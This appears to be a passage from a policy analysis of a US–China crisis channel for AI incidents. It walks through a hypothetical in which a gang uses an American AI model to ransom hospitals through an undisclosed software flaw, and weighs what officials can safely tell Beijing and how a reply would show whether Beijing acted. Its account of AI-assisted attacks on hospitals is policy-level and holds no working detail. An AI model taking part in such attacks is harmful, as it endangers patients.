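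By noon, American officials must decide whether to use the channel. Patients are in danger, and attacks on fourteen hospitals would probably require a large-scale response. The officials worry that the gang may have friends in a Chinese agency, and finding out first could take weeks. They can avoid the problem by sending only what a hospital needs, such as the names of the targets, the addresses of the gang's servers and a way to recognise the malicious files, and making no claim about who is responsible. They also leave out how the company caught the gang.

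It is harder to leave out how the gang is getting in. It is using an unknown flaw in software that both hospitals run, and the Sichuan hospital cannot protect itself without being told about the flaw. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and American researchers believe that Chinese spies can see these reports. The NSA has also kept flaws secret for its own use, so Beijing would have the same fear if it were sending the warning. The officials could ask the software's maker to publish a fix first, but several more hospitals might lose their files in the meantime.

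They send the notice at 1 p.m. in California, when it is 5 a.m. on Tuesday in Beijing. Someone there has to be awake, understand the notice and have the authority to call a hospital. If the notice goes to a trade official, there may be no response until the office opens, or none at all if Washington announced new chip controls the day before.

If a duty officer does read the notice, the officer learns that an American model has attacked a Chinese hospital and that the US government knows. Some of the officer's superiors may suspect that American spies are behind the attack and that the notice is a cover story. The notice cannot prove otherwise, but the hospital's engineers can look for the files it describes. If they find them, they can use the warning to protect other hospitals, whatever they think of the sender. This fits Sun Chenghao's view that a warning system does not need trust first.

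In a good reply, Beijing would confirm within an hour that it had received the notice, and report within a day or so whether it had found the files and what it had done about any servers in China. If a server in Guangdong then went offline, the Americans would have some evidence that Beijing had acted, even if nobody had been arrested. If the server was still running a week later, Beijing might be protecting the gang, or the notice might be stuck between two ministries. The Americans would have to ask again, and a later review could establish which it was.

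The case would be more awkward if the model were Chinese, because a Chinese official who reported that it had attacked a hospital in Ohio would give Washington another reason to restrict it. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne. The two governments could promise not to use notices as grounds for sanctions, but Trump could not make that promise for Congress.
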